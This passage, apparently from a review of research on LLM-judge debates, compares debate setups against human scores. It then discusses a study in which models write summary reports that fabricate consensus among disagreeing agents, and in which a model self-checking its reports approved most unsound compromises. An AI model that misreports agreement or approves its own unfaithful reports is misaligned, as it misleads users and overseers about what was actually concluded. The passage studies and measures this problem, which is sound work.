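| Neutral debate | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient debate | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same debate with scores hidden | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The ordinary single judge ranked the summaries most accurately and had a lower error than any of the debates, though its lead over the neutral debate was not statistically significant. Results on the essays were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.504 for the single judge and 0.424 for the strict and lenient debate.

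The strict judge, a single model instructed to assume that the summary has flaws, is close to the control that MADISSE lacks. The instruction lowered the average score by about a quarter of a point but had no statistically significant effect on the ranking, as one would expect if it made the judge stricter but no better at telling good summaries from bad ones. The scores combine all four criteria, so they don't show whether the same is true of faithfulness alone.

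Working alone, the strict judge scored summaries 0.61 lower than people did, and the lenient judge scored them 0.06 lower. The average of the two would be 0.34 too low, but the debate's final scores were 0.45 too low. The lenient judge shifted more than the strict one, perhaps because it is easier to point to a specific flaw than to argue that a summary has none.

Song and colleagues also considered whether seeing the scores caused the problem, since people's judgments tend to move toward a number they have just seen. Hiding the scores made the results worse and increased disagreement among the judges, so this anchoring is unlikely to be the main cause.

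The effect isn't universal, since GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation on the summaries fell from 0.481 to 0.296 in the strict and lenient debate, but Qwen3.5-27B's rose slightly, from 0.590 to 0.612. The lenient judge's low error could also be misleading. People gave these summaries high scores, so a generous judge's scores will be close to theirs even if it's worse at telling good summaries from bad ones.

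Two other studies of model judges found little benefit from debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best debate among small models was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the same model judging alone and 89.6% for the best single judge. In *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate makes a case about an essay, a skeptic answers it, and a judge scores the essay. Scores from judges that read only the skeptic barely agreed with human scores, and a second round of debate sharply reduced agreement.

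### Summaries that invent agreement

A model may also have to summarize a debate. A user may read only a report of what the agents concluded instead of the long transcript, and that report can be unfaithful too. For example, a report that all four agents in the library debate found the storm damage unsupported would be wrong about the third session, where Agent 3 never accepted this.

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, studied such reports in 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. They fed the agents conflicting information to create deadlocks. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a report under instructions that favored consensus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each sentence against the transcript and the agents' source material. The measure is

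provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences in the report

The first drafts averaged 0.288 in high-conflict debates and 0.183 in low-conflict ones. The system identified the unsupported sentences and had the writer revise the draft, up to a fixed number of times, which raised the averages to 0.617 and 0.586. If a report still scored below 0.95, the system withheld it and listed the unresolved claims and conflicting sources instead. This happened in 75% of the high-conflict cases and 60% of the low-conflict ones.

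Any unsupported sentence, including a new recommendation, lowers the score, so these figures don't measure how often the writer invented a consensus. Masłowski and Chudziak attribute the problem to pressure to reach closure, but the first drafts were worse when conflict was low. The writer also had no option to report that the committee hadn't agreed. Offering that option in the prompt would be a much simpler remedy than the system, and is the obvious baseline for it.

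Gemini 3 Flash approved 85.6% of the unsound compromises when it checked its own reports, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 63.3% of the same texts and gave them an average fidelity of 0.300. No person independently verified these judgments, so the stronger model is both the checker and the standard of correctness.

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates, the debate transcripts with two reports on each. Two thirds found the ordinary report more fluent. For a debate that ended in deadlock, however, 25 of the 33 said the report that openly described the disagreement was more faithful. They also trusted it more, rating it 3.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary report. In a second case, without a deadlock, they trusted the two reports about equally.

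MADISSE avoids this error because it doesn't have a model merge the agents' views into one account. But when adjudicators decide a session, it returns the explanation of one adjudicator picked at random from the majority. A user who reads only that explanation may never learn that the agents disagreed.
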